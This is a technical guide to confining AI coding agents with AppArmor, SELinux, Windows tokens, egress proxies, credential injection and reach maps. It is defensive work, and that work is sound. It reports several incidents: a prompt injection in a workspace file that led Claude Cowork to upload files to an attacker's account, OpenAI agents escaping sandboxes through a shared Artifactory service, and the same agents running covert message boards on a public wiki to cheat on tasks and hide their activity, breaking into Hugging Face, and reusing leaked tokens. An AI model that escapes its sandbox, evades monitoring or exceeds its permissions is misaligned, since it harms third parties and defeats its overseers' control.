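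AppArmor, another Linux security system, attaches a profile to a program. The profile lists what the program may do, and AppArmor refuses everything else. When a confined program starts another, its profile also determines which limits the new program gets. AppArmor's *Profiles quick reference* sets out the choices:

| Choice | Limits on the new program | Does it satisfy the cascade rule? |
|---|---|---|
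| Inherit | The caller's profile | Yes |
| Change profile | A separate profile written for the new program, or a child profile for use when this caller starts it | Only if the new profile allows nothing beyond the caller's rights |
| Run unconfined | No AppArmor restrictions | No |

Inheritance is the safest default for an agent, though it may give a program more access than it needs. A code formatter that inherits the agent's profile can contact the mirror, even though it does not need to. A separate profile could remove that right, but it could also add rights the agent lacks, because AppArmor replaces the old profile with the new one.

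The unconfined option removes the boundary. AppArmor's manual reserves it for very special cases and warns that a profile using its basic form "provides negligible security". That form also lets the caller influence the new program through environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts), for example by making it load extra code. AppArmor offers versions of both the unconfined and change-profile options that clear dangerous variables first, and a team should normally use these when the new program has rights its caller lacks.

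A policy author can also specify whether a new program that has no profile fails to start, inherits the caller's profile or runs unconfined. The quick reference often recommends the unconfined fallback over the plain unconfined option, because the program will come under a profile if someone adds one later. That is an improvement for a desktop document viewer, but a program started by an agent would still run unconfined whenever its profile is missing, so inheritance is the better fallback for agents.

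AppArmor can enforce the cascade rule exactly by stacking profiles. According to AppArmor's *AA_STACK_PROFILE(2)*, a process with stacked profiles has only the permissions that all of them allow, so adding a profile can never loosen its limits. In the manual's example, a program reads the system's list of accounts, adds a profile without that permission, and then fails to read the list again.

Files that are already open may remain usable after AppArmor adds a profile, so a launcher must close any that the agent should not have. Adding the profile when the next program starts is also safer, because the new program replaces the old one's memory, which may contain secrets.

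AppArmor's *Stacking*, a partly unfinished guide, shows how to apply this to a whole system. An administrator writes a global profile and stacks it with each application's own profile, so a browser, for example, runs under both. If the global profile instead lets applications switch to their own profiles, they escape the global limits. The guide also warns against letting programs freely mount file systems, because they could use mounts to bypass the global rules.

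### SELinux and Windows

SELinux labels every process and file and decides access by rules about those labels. A process's label puts it in a domain, which determines what it may do. When a process starts another program, the new process may stay in the same domain or move to a different one. *Meaning of permissions in SELinux*, an older guide from the seedit project, lists separate permissions for running a file without changing domain and for using a file as the entry point to a new domain.

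A new domain may have more rights than the old one. Red Hat's *SELinux Contexts* gives the example of the password program. When a user starts it from a shell, the process moves to a domain that can update the protected password file, which the shell cannot do. This is a deliberate exception to the cascade rule. To limit it, SELinux lets a process enter the domain only by running a program file with the right label.

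SELinux may also leave the agent unrestricted. According to Red Hat's *Targeted Policy*, the default policy on Red Hat Enterprise Linux puts logged-in users in an unconfined domain, and an agent that a developer starts from a terminal will normally run there too. If an attacker takes over an unconfined process, only ordinary file permissions still limit it, according to Red Hat's *Unconfined Processes*. The team therefore needs to check which domain the agent and its child processes run in, as well as whether SELinux is switched on.

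On Windows, each process has an access token that records its user account, groups and privileges. Windows compares the token with a file's permissions when the process tries to open the file. A new process normally receives a copy of its parent's token, so a launcher can start the agent with a restricted token and the agent's child processes will inherit the restrictions. For one kind of restricted token, Windows checks access against both the account's normal identities and a second, limiting list, and grants only the access that both checks allow, as with AppArmor's stacking. A program with another account's password could start a process under a different token, which is another reason to keep credentials away from the agent.

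Windows can also put processes in a job object, a group whose members share limits on memory, processor time and the number of processes. Child processes normally join their parent's job, but the job's settings can allow them to break away, so the launcher should leave that option off. The launcher can also have Windows end every process in the job when the step finishes, so that none keeps using its access. A job does not control which files its members may open, so it must be used with a restricted token.

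### When a program legitimately needs more

Strict intersection breaks programs whose purpose is to use a right their caller lacks. Suppose the team requires a digital signature on every commit. Git starts a signing tool, which must read a private key in the developer's home directory. The agent is not allowed to read that directory, so under the cascade rule the signing tool is not allowed to either, and the commit fails. Giving the agent access to the key would fix the commit, but it would also let every test and library read it.

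The team could instead have the signing tool switch to its own profile, which lets it read the key but not use the network, start other programs or open unrelated files. AppArmor's stacking guide outlines a similar arrangement for two standard programs. A general profile stops programs from changing the account files or reading the keys for SSH, a tool for logging in to other computers. The password program switches to a profile that lets it change the account files but not read the SSH keys, and the SSH program gets the opposite exception. Most programs that either one starts return to the general profile, so they do not inherit the extra permission.

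This pattern works best when the privileged program does one fixed thing. The Linux password program can change the protected file, but it restricts which changes each user can make. A general signing tool may be able to export the private key as well as sign with it. AppArmor's rules control what the tool can access, but not which of its functions the agent can request, so the agent could use the tool as a confused deputy and get the key from its output.

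A broker, a separate program outside the boundary that checks the agent's requests and carries them out, can offer a narrower service. In this case, it would hold the signing key and accept only requests to sign a named commit. It would read the commit itself, check that it belongs to the job's branch and changes only permitted files, and return the signature. The agent could not ask the broker to export the key, because the broker would have no export function.

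The broker has to act on exactly what it checked, as Sandlock's supervisor does when it connects to a host for a sandboxed program. A signing broker should therefore sign the exact commit it inspected. If it checked a branch name and then signed whatever the branch contained, another process could substitute a different commit in between.

A broker takes more work than a profile because somebody has to write its checks and connect it to git. A flaw in the broker could also let the agent misuse authority outside the sandbox. Using brokers for everything can break tools, as Commey found with ZTAC. A broker for a single operation is much easier to review and affects only the programs that need it.

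The choice also depends on which other restrictions are in place. Changing the AppArmor profile cannot override an outer Landlock layer, so the signing tool still could not read the key. Salaün says the `no_new_privs` flag prevents transitions that raise privileges through other security systems, so it can also block the profile change itself. A team that confines the whole harness with Landlock therefore needs a broker or a separate step outside the sandbox.

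For the parser job, the best solution is to avoid the exception. The developer's signature would suggest that the developer vouches for a change nobody has reviewed yet. The agent can push an unsigned commit to its draft branch, and a person can sign the reviewed version when merging it. If the team requires signed commits, a broker can sign the agent's commits with a separate key that identifies the agent.

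### What a published ringfencing policy leaves open

ThreatLocker's policy for Claude Code shows how a company might combine program rules with limits on what those programs can do. Pomaranski explains that the limits apply to both the agent and the tools it commonly starts. The policy is a general starting point that each organisation has to fit to the job.

| Part of the policy | What it allows | What the team should check |
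|---|---|---|
| Programs | Git, GitHub's desktop and command-line tools, Python, Node.js, Bruno and the Azure command-line tool | Which of these the job needs |
| Monitored files | Claude Code's configuration, shell scripts for its workflows and git's own data | Whether the agent can write to these files or only read them |
| Internet | Listed domains belonging to Anthropic, GitHub, Google's storage service and the messaging company Intercom | Whether the job can use narrower addresses |
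| Project-specific tools, shells and container tools | Only what the customer adds | Where the programs are stored and which limits apply to them |

The program list is too wide for the parser job. It includes Bruno, which sends test requests to web services, and the Azure tool, which manages resources in Microsoft's cloud. The Azure tool may also use a login the developer has already set up, which would let the agent reach the company's cloud systems. The team should remove both programs. Pomaranski also recommends trimming ThreatLocker's separate policy on MCP servers, which covers 19 servers because different organisations use different ones.

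If the file exceptions allow writing, the agent may be able to change its own settings or git's hooks, which NVIDIA's rule on configuration files forbids. An exception that lets git record a commit should not cover the files that determine which commands git runs.

Allowing a domain in the internet rules also allows all its subdomains. For example, ThreatLocker's policy for Google's coding agent Antigravity lists `run.app`, under which Google hosts its customers' programs. Pomaranski suggests using the log from monitor-only mode to find the specific subdomains an organisation needs.

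Project-specific tools are the hardest programs to add to an allowlist, because they often run from folders within the project. If the agent can write to those folders, a rule that approves programs by path will also approve any program the agent puts there.

The parser job's file rules deal with this by making installed libraries read-only after the install step. A team could also approve a program by its hash, a short value calculated from the file's contents, so that a changed file no longer matches. This works well for a compiled program with a fixed function, but it is much less useful for a build tool, because the agent can change what the tool does by editing its build file and leaving the tool itself untouched.

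Some Windows developers also need a shell, such as Git Bash or PowerShell, or the Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL), which runs Linux programs on Windows. ThreatLocker lets the customer decide whether to allow these. Adding a shell is a smaller concession than it may seem, because the policy already allows Python and Node.js, which can run almost any code. It matters more whether the shell and every program it starts have the same file and internet limits as the agent. The team should check this separately for WSL, since a rule for Windows programs may not apply to Linux programs running inside it.

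It is harder to make the agent's limits follow programs started through container tools such as Docker Desktop, because a service that is already running starts them, so they do not descend from the agent. The parser job does not need containers inside its sandbox, so the team should leave these tools out.

Before enforcing the policy, the team should test how it handles a program that another company policy already approves. For example, PowerShell may have wide rights so that administrators can do their work. If Python starts PowerShell during the parser job and PowerShell receives those rights, the policy has failed in the same way as it did with the transfer client in the worked example. The team can fix this by applying the agent's limits to PowerShell whenever the agent or any program descended from it starts PowerShell, or by blocking that launch while leaving administrators' own use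 unchanged.

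## Restricting the network

Network rules limit where an agent can send the data that file rules let it read. The team needs both because the parser agent must read a whole private repository, which may still contain a key that nobody remembered to remove. NVIDIA's red team lists network limits among its mandatory controls. Blocking connections to arbitrary sites prevents data theft unless an attacker finds a further flaw. It also stops malicious code from opening a connection that would let the attacker control the machine.

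The parser job needs to reach the package mirror, the code host and, because the harness runs inside the boundary, the service that runs the model. Landlock cannot filter connections by host, so the team also needs an egress proxy, a program that checks outgoing requests against the policy and forwards only those the policy allows.

### The route of one request

To push the finished fix to the code host, git needs the host's numerical address. It normally gets this by sending the host's name to a resolver, a server that finds addresses through the Domain Name System (DNS). The resolver can refuse names that are not on a list, but it cannot inspect what git then sends to the host.

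A DNS lookup can also send data out of the network. If a resolver has no stored address for a name, it sends a query to a server chosen by the domain's owner, who can read the full name. Malicious code can therefore hide a short secret in the name, as in the attack on Claude Code's network diagnostic. NVIDIA recommends limiting lookups to designated trusted resolvers. This doesn't help much if a trusted resolver forwards every query, so the resolver should also block unlisted names. In September 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, an OpenAI agent in training got around its internet restrictions through a gap in DNS filtering, and the company then restricted lookups to a limited list and added two independent layers of blocking.

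Blocking all DNS lookups from inside the sandbox is safer still. In the container setup that Anthropic's deployment guide describes, lookups and direct connections to other hosts both fail. Git gives the proxy the host's name, and the proxy looks up the address.

A firewall between the sandbox and the internet can check the address and port of each connection, but it can't reliably identify the website because many unrelated sites may share an address. It is best used here to block every connection that doesn't come from the proxy.

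The proxy can check the host's name. For an encrypted web request, git has the proxy open a tunnel to the code host, and the proxy then relays data in both directions. The encryption hides from the proxy the path (the part of the web address after the host's name), the method (whether git is requesting or submitting something), the login and the content. The proxy can still measure how much data passes and when, but it can't identify which repository receives it.

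By default, the proxy in Anthropic's open-source sandbox runtime relies on the host name the program supplies. On some large hosting networks that serve many sites, the encrypted request may be for a different site from the one the program named. Anthropic therefore advises teams that need stronger guarantees to use a proxy that decrypts and inspects each request, then encrypts it again before forwarding it. Programs in the sandbox must accept this proxy's certificate, and somebody has to manage those certificates. The proxy can also read every password that passes through it, so an attacker has more to gain by compromising it.

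Any proxy may also break traffic the policy allows. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) records an outage in June 2026 that stopped agents from starting under the default configuration. The sandbox's proxy did not support the WebSocket protocol, which the agents needed for two-way connections. The team's trial run should therefore go through the proxy.

Finally, the code host decrypts the request and checks whether the login permits the push. It can read everything git sent, but it cannot determine whether the developer wanted the push or a hijacked agent made it.

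### Closing the routes around the proxy

Most programs read their proxy settings from environment variables. Git and pip, Python's package installer, follow these settings, but Anthropic's guide notes that some programs bypass the proxy and connect directly. Node.js's standard function for web requests ignores the settings by default. Malicious code can ignore them too, so a proxy that depends on these settings restricts only the programs that follow them and is not a security boundary.

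The proxy becomes part of the boundary when the sandbox has no other working route out. Anthropic's guide describes several ways to arrange this. A container can run with no network and reach a proxy on the host through a local socket (a channel between programs on the same machine). A virtual machine can have no external network interface and reach the proxy through a private channel. In a cloud data centre, the team can put the agent on a network with no route to the internet and have the firewall block all outgoing connections except those to the proxy.

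With the other routes closed, a program that ignores the proxy settings gets an error, and the team can fix its configuration. If a direct route exists, the same program works normally and its requests never appear in the proxy's log, so nobody has a reason to investigate. For programs that have no proxy setting, the team can use a transparent proxy, which receives connections that the network redirects to it.

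The agent must not be able to change the proxy's rules either. GitLab's *Project-level Network Access Control for Remote Flows* describes a design that stores each project's network rules in a repository file and guards changes with branch protection and review. Developers can see and discuss the rules, but the design works only if the system reads the reviewed version and never the agent's edited copy. For the parser job, keeping the rules outside the sandbox is simpler.

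### What an allowed domain lets the agent do

Claude Cowork's allowlist included Anthropic's own address, `api.anthropic.com`, which the product needs to reach the model. An outside researcher showed Anthropic that this entry also let an attacker steal files.

The attack began with a malicious file in the user's workspace. It contained hidden instructions and an API key (a password for programs) for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the workspace and used the attacker's key to upload them through Anthropic's file storage service. The proxy forwarded the request because the destination was on the allowlist, and the files arrived in the attacker's account.

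The virtual machine had isolated the agent as intended, and the proxy had applied its rule correctly. The rule was too broad because it checked the destination but not whose account would receive the data. Anthropic had thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations and now considers it better to treat each entry as a grant of capabilities. Allowing a domain gives the agent every function it can reach there, including ones the team never uses.

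A team reviewing an allowlist should therefore look up what each service can do and who could receive data through it. Allowing a cloud storage service may allow uploads to any customer's storage, and allowing a code host may let the agent publish files under a stranger's account. The attacker only needs an account with the service, so this risk exists even when the company running it is trustworthy. An approved service may also have security flaws, and InfoQ (2026) warns that a compromised one can give attackers a way through the allowlist.

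Anthropic fixed Cowork by adding a proxy that intercepts traffic to the Anthropic API. Each virtual machine receives a token for its own session, and the proxy forwards only requests that carry this token, so it rejects the attacker's key even though the destination is the same. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. An injected instruction might still cause Claude to upload a file, but the file would go to the user's account, where the attacker could not read it.

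The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine. Anthropic could not make the check on its own servers, because a request from Cowork looks the same there as one from any other program that uses the API. A proxy inside the virtual machine can identify the machine's traffic, but code that took full control of the machine might be able to disable the proxy. A team building a similar system should consider putting the check on the host, which can also identify that traffic and is harder for the agent's code to tamper with.

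### Domain, path, account and content

Network products often let administrators set rules by host. In Docker's *Network policies*, for example, rules control which hosts and services a sandbox can reach, and administrators configure logins separately. The Cowork case shows why a team may need to check more than the host.

| Basis of the rule | What the proxy must be able to read | What the rule can prevent | What it can miss |
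|---|---|---|---|
| Domain | The host's name | Connections to unlisted hosts | Misuse of any function or account at a listed host |
| Path and method | The decrypted address and method | Use of other repositories or functions, where the address identifies them | Differences that appear only in the content of the request |
| Account | The decrypted login | Use of an attacker's account | Misuse of the approved account, and functions that need no login |
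| Content | The whole decrypted request | Sending recognisable secrets or forbidden commands | Secrets in a disguised form |

Domain rules need few resources and work on encrypted traffic, so they are a sensible first limit for every destination. They are enough on their own when the host offers only one narrow function, as with a mirror that can only supply approved packages.

How well path and method rules work depends on how a service arranges its addresses. Git includes the repository's name in the path and uses different paths for fetching and pushing, so a proxy can distinguish the two actions. It could not do so by method alone, because git uses POST, the web's usual method for submitting data, for both. Other services receive all requests at a single address and specify the action in the content, so a path rule is almost useless.

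Account rules stop the agent from using credentials it finds or receives. An agent may use such credentials even when no attacker is involved. OpenAI reports that, in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another lab's agent had left in public. A proxy that removed every token except the approved one would have blocked this if it could decrypt the traffic.

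Content rules are the hardest to make reliable. A proxy can look for the exact text of a known key, but not for every way a program might disguise it, which is how two of Commey's attacks got past ZTAC. A content rule works better when it checks a field with a few valid values, such as whether a new pull request is a draft, than when it searches free text for secrets. Labels that stay attached to data as it moves offer another approach. Anthropic's proxies for Claude Code and Cowork can also inspect tool results before they reach the model, which may catch injected instructions.

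### Credentials the agent never sees

The parser agent must use an account at the code host, but it doesn't need to hold the account's credential. Anthropic recommends credential injection, where a proxy outside the boundary stores the credential. The agent sends its request without the credential. The proxy checks the request, adds the credential and forwards it, and the agent receives only the reply.

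The proxy must be able to read a request to add anything to it, so an ordinary encrypted tunnel won't work. For requests to the model, Claude Code can send unencrypted text to a local proxy, which adds the key and encrypts the request before forwarding it. For other services, the team can use a decrypting proxy or give the agent a tool that passes commands to a program outside the boundary. For example, the agent could use the tool to request a git push, and a git proxy on the host would log in and push the branch. The tool avoids the need to decrypt the agent's traffic, but someone has to write it.

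Credential injection prevents the agent from copying the credential into a file, printing it in a test log or sending it to someone who could use it later. It does not stop the agent from using the account. If the token allows deleting the repository and the proxy forwards a delete request, the agent can delete the repository without ever seeing the token, which makes the proxy a confused deputy. The team should give the token as few rights as possible and have the proxy check each request before adding the token.

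The proxy must also add the token only to requests for the code host, since adding it to other requests would expose it to other hosts. It should block requests to create new credentials, because the agent could use them to bypass the proxy. Some services have diagnostic pages that return a request to its sender, including the credentials, and the proxy should block these too.

Cowork instead keeps the user's main credentials on the host and gives the virtual machine a session token with reduced rights. Code inside the virtual machine may be able to steal this token, but it would be much less useful than the user's credentials, and Anthropic can revoke it without affecting the user's own login.

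### When read-only access permits writing

To let an agent research a question on the web without posting anything, a team can have the proxy allow only GET requests, which ask for a page, and block methods such as POST. By convention, a GET request changes nothing on the site, but the proxy cannot make sites follow this convention. Willison (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that some web applications change data in response to GET requests.

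*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, Reuters, 4 September 2026) describes agents that stored notes on DseWiki, a public German-language wiki for programmers. Researchers led by the nonprofit Nightingale found more than 15,000 edits by agents. The agents used the wiki as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks, get around restrictions and hide what they were doing. When a moderator began deleting pages, the agents created backups.

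The researchers attributed the edits to OpenAI's agents on circumstantial evidence. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company, and much of the activity came from Microsoft cloud servers, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly afterwards. When Reuters published its report, OpenAI had not confirmed the attribution and said it had not had a chance to review the findings. It acknowledged the incident the next day, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

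The number of other sites involved is less certain. A second Reuters report, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, describes similar messages on more than ten other sites. Investigators' counts differed, with one group finding 23, and Reuters could not verify each claim. OpenAI did not directly answer questions about the number. As of 10 September, it had acknowledged only the German wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

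OpenAI has not publicly explained how or why its agents wrote to these sites. The researchers think OpenAI probably allowed the agents to search the web for answers but not to post, and Willison similarly infers that the sandbox relied on GET requests being harmless. If they are right, the restriction failed because it depended on thousands of unknown websites following the convention that GET requests don't change data.

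A GET request can carry information out even when the site follows the convention. The address may include search terms or other text, which the site's owner can record. An agent can therefore send a message to an attacker who controls the site just by requesting a page.

The team can reduce both risks by allowing reads only from sites whose behaviour it has checked, or remove them by giving the agent a stored copy of the pages it needs. For the parser job, the launcher can put the relevant documentation in the sandbox before the agent starts. Open-ended research is harder, because nobody knows in advance which pages will be useful. A research agent with broad web access should therefore have no access to private files.

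### Network rules for the parser job

The launcher can fetch the repository before the agent starts, so the agent needs to reach the code host only when the fix is ready. The network rules could then be as follows.

| Destination | When | What the proxy allows | Credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | Whole job, for the harness only | Requests to run the chosen model | The proxy adds a token for this session |
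| Package mirror | Install step | Downloads of libraries on the approved list | None, or a token that can only download |
| Code host | After the tests pass | One push to the job's new branch and one new draft pull request in this repository | The proxy adds a token for this repository |
| DNS resolvers | Never from inside the sandbox | Nothing; the proxy looks up the three hosts itself | None |
| Everything else | Never | Nothing; the proxy records the refused request | None |

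The parser job needs no approval prompt for unlisted connections, because its destinations are known and the developer may not be there to answer.

The harness must reach the model through the proxy throughout the job, but a test with access to the same proxy could also send it text. The harness should therefore run the tests in an inner sandbox with no network and no access to the proxy's socket.

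The model service also receives whatever the harness puts in its requests, which will probably include much of the source code. No network rule can prevent this while the agent uses a remote model, so the company has to decide beforehand whether it trusts that service with the code.

The code host needs the most careful rule. GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* gives a sample configuration that allows `gitlab.com` and all its subdomains. An entry like this is easy to write and rarely breaks anything. The table below compares it with a rule that covers one repository, one branch and draft pull requests.

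| What the agent tries to do | Whole-domain rule | Single-repository rule |
|---|---|---|
| Push the fix to the job's branch | Allows it | Allows it |
| Open a draft pull request | Allows it | Allows it |
| Upload the source code to a stranger's repository, using the stranger's token | Allows it | Refuses it |
| Post a comment in a public project | Allows it if the agent has a suitable login | Refuses it |
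| Read instructions from a stranger's repository | Allows it | Refuses it |
| Merge the fix | Allows it if the token has that right | Refuses it |
| Include a secret in the branch or the pull request's description | Allows it | Allows it |

Agents have already misused code hosts. The law firm Steptoe describes tests at the AI Security Institute in which agents in separate runs, mostly of Anthropic's Mythos 5, left instructions for later agents in a public GitHub repository. IT Brief reports that an OpenAI model, told to share its results only in Slack, got around restrictions on outside access and opened a pull request in a public repository. The single-repository rule would block both actions, provided the agent could not bypass the proxy.

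A decrypting proxy can't enforce this rule by reading only a request's path, which names the repository. Git puts the branch's name in the content of a push, and the setting that makes a pull request a draft is usually in the content too. A token limited to the repository may not help, because permission to push a branch can also include permission to merge. The team could extend the proxy to parse the content of these requests, but a small broker outside the boundary would be easier to review. It would let the agent do only two things: push to the named branch and open a draft pull request from it. The code host should also require a person's approval for any change to the main branch, so that a mistake in the broker doesn't lead to a merge.

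Neither rule stops the agent from putting a secret in the fix. But under the single-repository rule, only people and programs with access to the private repository can read it there, while under the whole-domain rule the agent could publish it to anyone.

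## Services outside the boundary that act for the agent

When the parser agent pushes a branch, the code host stores it using the host's own permissions, on a computer the agent's limits do not cover. Services on the developer's machine can act for an agent in the same way. The team therefore has to work out what the agent could cause each service to do, as well as what the agent can do itself.

### Where inherited limits stop

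A background service usually starts when the machine boots or the user logs in, so it does not descend from the agent or inherit its limits. When the agent sends it a request, the kernel checks only whether the agent may contact the service. If the service then opens a file, the kernel checks the service's rights, not the agent's.

Suppose the agent holds the rights Eₐ and the service holds Rₛ. Under the cascade rule, a request from the agent should use only rights in Eₐ ∩ Rₛ, but the service can use everything in Rₛ. The team usually can't put the whole service under the agent's limits, because other people need it to do more, so the service has to limit each request according to who sent it. Otherwise, it can become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

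Five kinds of service often cause this problem. One is the package proxy, which fetches libraries from public collections and keeps copies for later requests. The parser job's mirror is an example.

| Service | What the agent gives it | Rights it may use | How to limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container manager | A request to start a container | An administrator's, including access to the host's folders | Block the agent from contacting it, or run a separate one inside a virtual machine |
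| Editor | A settings file or program in the project | The developer's | Keep the agent's working copy out of the editor, or confine the programs the editor starts |
| Local MCP server | A tool call | The user's, plus any login it stores | Give it a login that covers only the task |
| Build system | A branch containing tests and scripts | The build account's, which may include secrets | Build unreviewed branches in a sandbox without secrets |
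| Package proxy | The name of a library | Its own internet connection and storage | Restrict its destinations and stop agents from writing to its storage |

An editor may act without a request because it reads project files automatically. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) describes boundary failures in four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent wrote something that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran, loaded or treated as safe, so the agent did not have to break the sandbox itself. For example, one of Cursor's editor extensions ran a program file that the agent had changed inside its sandbox. In another case, agents in three of the tools could use a container manager to do work their sandboxes prohibited. The developers have since fixed both flaws.

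Cohen and colleagues work for Pillar Security, which sells software that monitors such handoffs. Their collection of successful attacks also does not show how common these attacks are. But published advisories confirm several of the flaws. The researchers recommend blocking access to privileged local services unless the job needs them, and running an editor's helper programs under the same policy as the agent.

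### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They had left their sandboxes through a service they were allowed to use. OpenAI published a technical report in August that traces the events back to the spring.

OpenAI gave each training or test run its own container. The containers installed libraries through Artifactory, JFrog's package service, which OpenAI hosted inside its research network so that the containers did not need to contact public package collections directly. However, many runs used the same Artifactory credential, agents could leave files on it that other runs could read, and Artifactory had its own connection to the internet.

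The first known file an agent wrote to Artifactory dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in training was working on a spreadsheet that depended on files the agent could not reach, so it tried to make Artifactory fetch outside material. The attempt failed but left a file in Artifactory's storage. On 12 May, another agent left a note there asking for a missing file, and the next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own. The shared credential already let agents create this message board, so they did not need a security flaw.

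By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from the board. On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models can find and exploit security flaws, used a different flaw to gain administrator rights over Artifactory. OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or tools noticed | What happened next |
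|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Agents continued to misuse Artifactory through June |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
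| 5 July | After Artifactory failed under the agents' activity, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and reported the flaw to JFrog; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity linked to Artifactory | OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

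The decision on 27 June looks like the clearest mistake, because responders already knew about the message board and the route through the network. In early July, the leaders of incident detection and response still did not realise how important the agents' communication was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI missed warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

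The repairs of 5 and 6 July removed the shared credential from new runs, blocked the vulnerable functions and restricted the types of request agents could send. But Artifactory could still reach the internet. The rebuilt service came online early on 6 July, and about 47 hours later agents used it to get out again. They also recreated the message board by writing messages in folder names instead of in files. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned board between 7 and 13 July.

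The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to their evaluation tasks. Between 10 and 13 July, they used credentials that people had left exposed on the internet, together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code on 41 of its production servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. OpenAI linked the break-in to the agents on 20 July, when its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved.

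Artifactory's storage also let one run use what another had obtained. On 19 July, an agent using a different model found a signing key and other material from earlier runs in storage that anyone on the network could read. It used them to regain administrator access. Agents had also replaced a trusted container image in Artifactory's cache with one of their own, although OpenAI found no evidence that another run had used it.

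After discovering the connection, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym evaluation and required the affected research workloads to run in microVMs. It initially denied these workloads all outbound access and later removed Artifactory from that environment. Its new design has two independent layers of network isolation and prevents workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits.

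JFrog released a fix for all its customers. But in September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) cited reports that attackers were exploiting another flaw in Artifactory. Teams should install such fixes quickly but also assume that a service this complex may have other flaws.

### How the test differed from ordinary use

The incident does not show how often an ordinary office or coding agent would behave this way. OpenAI ran the evaluation without its production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release, carried out most of the activity. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, with reduced safeguards. Ziv Karliner, Pillar's chief executive, likewise writes in SC Media that the test did not represent a typical company's use of agents.

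OpenAI later measured how often agents in ExploitGym tried to compromise the systems around them. Using its production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The test was preliminary and OpenAI was responsible for the incident, so outside confirmation would be valuable.

Impossible tasks seem to have contributed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a task that some model had solved. Ordinary tasks can also be impossible, for example because a file is missing or a login has expired. The attempts in May began with ordinary tasks like these in training rather than with hacking tests.

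Ordinary deployments can have the same weakness. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) points out that any job that runs code behind a list of permitted destinations depends on those destinations in the same way. Its examples include build runners, hosted sandboxes and tool servers. An agent that takes control of one of these services can reach everything the service can.

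### Calculating reach

A team can calculate an agent's reach by drawing a map with each program, service and shared storage area as a node. An arrow from A to B means A can cause B to act, either by sending a request or by writing something that B later reads and follows. The agent's reach includes every node it can get to along the arrows.

Let R₀ contain only the agent. At each step, the team adds every node that an arrow leads to from a node already in the set:

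Rₖ₊₁ = Rₖ ∪ {v : some u in Rₖ has an arrow to v}.

The calculation ends when a step adds nothing new. The team then lists what each node in the final set can read, change or contact.

The parser job uses three outside services: the model service, the package mirror and the code host. We assume that the mirror can fetch files from anywhere on the internet and that the code host starts build automation whenever it receives a branch.

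| From | To | What the first can cause the second to do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Model service | Generate text |
| Agent | Package mirror | Supply a library |
| Agent | Code host | Store a branch and open a draft pull request |
| Code host | Build automation | Run the branch's tests |
| Build automation | Package mirror | Supply a library |
| Package mirror | Any site on the internet | Send a file |

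The policy ends the agent's access to the mirror when the installation finishes, which removes the arrow from the agent to the mirror. The next table compares this with removing the arrow from the mirror to the internet.

| Step | Full map | Without agent → mirror | Without mirror → internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model service, mirror, code host | Model service, code host | Model service, mirror, code host |
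| 2 | Build automation, any internet site | Build automation | Build automation |
| 3 | Nothing new | Mirror | Nothing new |
| 4 | – | Any internet site | – |
| Can the agent reach the whole internet? | Yes | Yes | No |

Removing the agent's access to the mirror adds steps but doesn't stop the agent from reaching it. The agent can put code in a test and push the branch, and the build automation will run that code with its own access to the mirror. A draft pull request may be enough to trigger the run. During the Hugging Face intrusion, agents opened one in a private repository, and automation ran their code even though nobody merged the change.

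Removing the mirror's internet connection closes both routes. The team can fill the mirror with approved libraries beforehand so it never has to fetch anything during the job. If the mirror must stay up to date, the team can limit it to a few public collections, which then become nodes on the map with arrows of their own. The team must also check whether the build automation has its own internet connection, which would add another arrow.

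A path on the map shows where harm might be possible but does not prove that it is. For example, the mirror may fetch only correctly named library files, which gives the agent much less freedom than an open connection. It is therefore useful to draw one map of what each service does by design and another that assumes a hostile caller has taken control of the service and can use all of its connections. Artifactory looked much less dangerous on the first kind of map than it turned out to be.

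The map also needs arrows leading out of websites that can act for the agent, because the agent may be able to reach other sites through them. On 26 May, agents with access to a permitted web service created a small program on Hugging Face, which hosts programs for its users, and used the program to relay requests to other sites. OpenAI found no evidence that this contributed to the July break-in.

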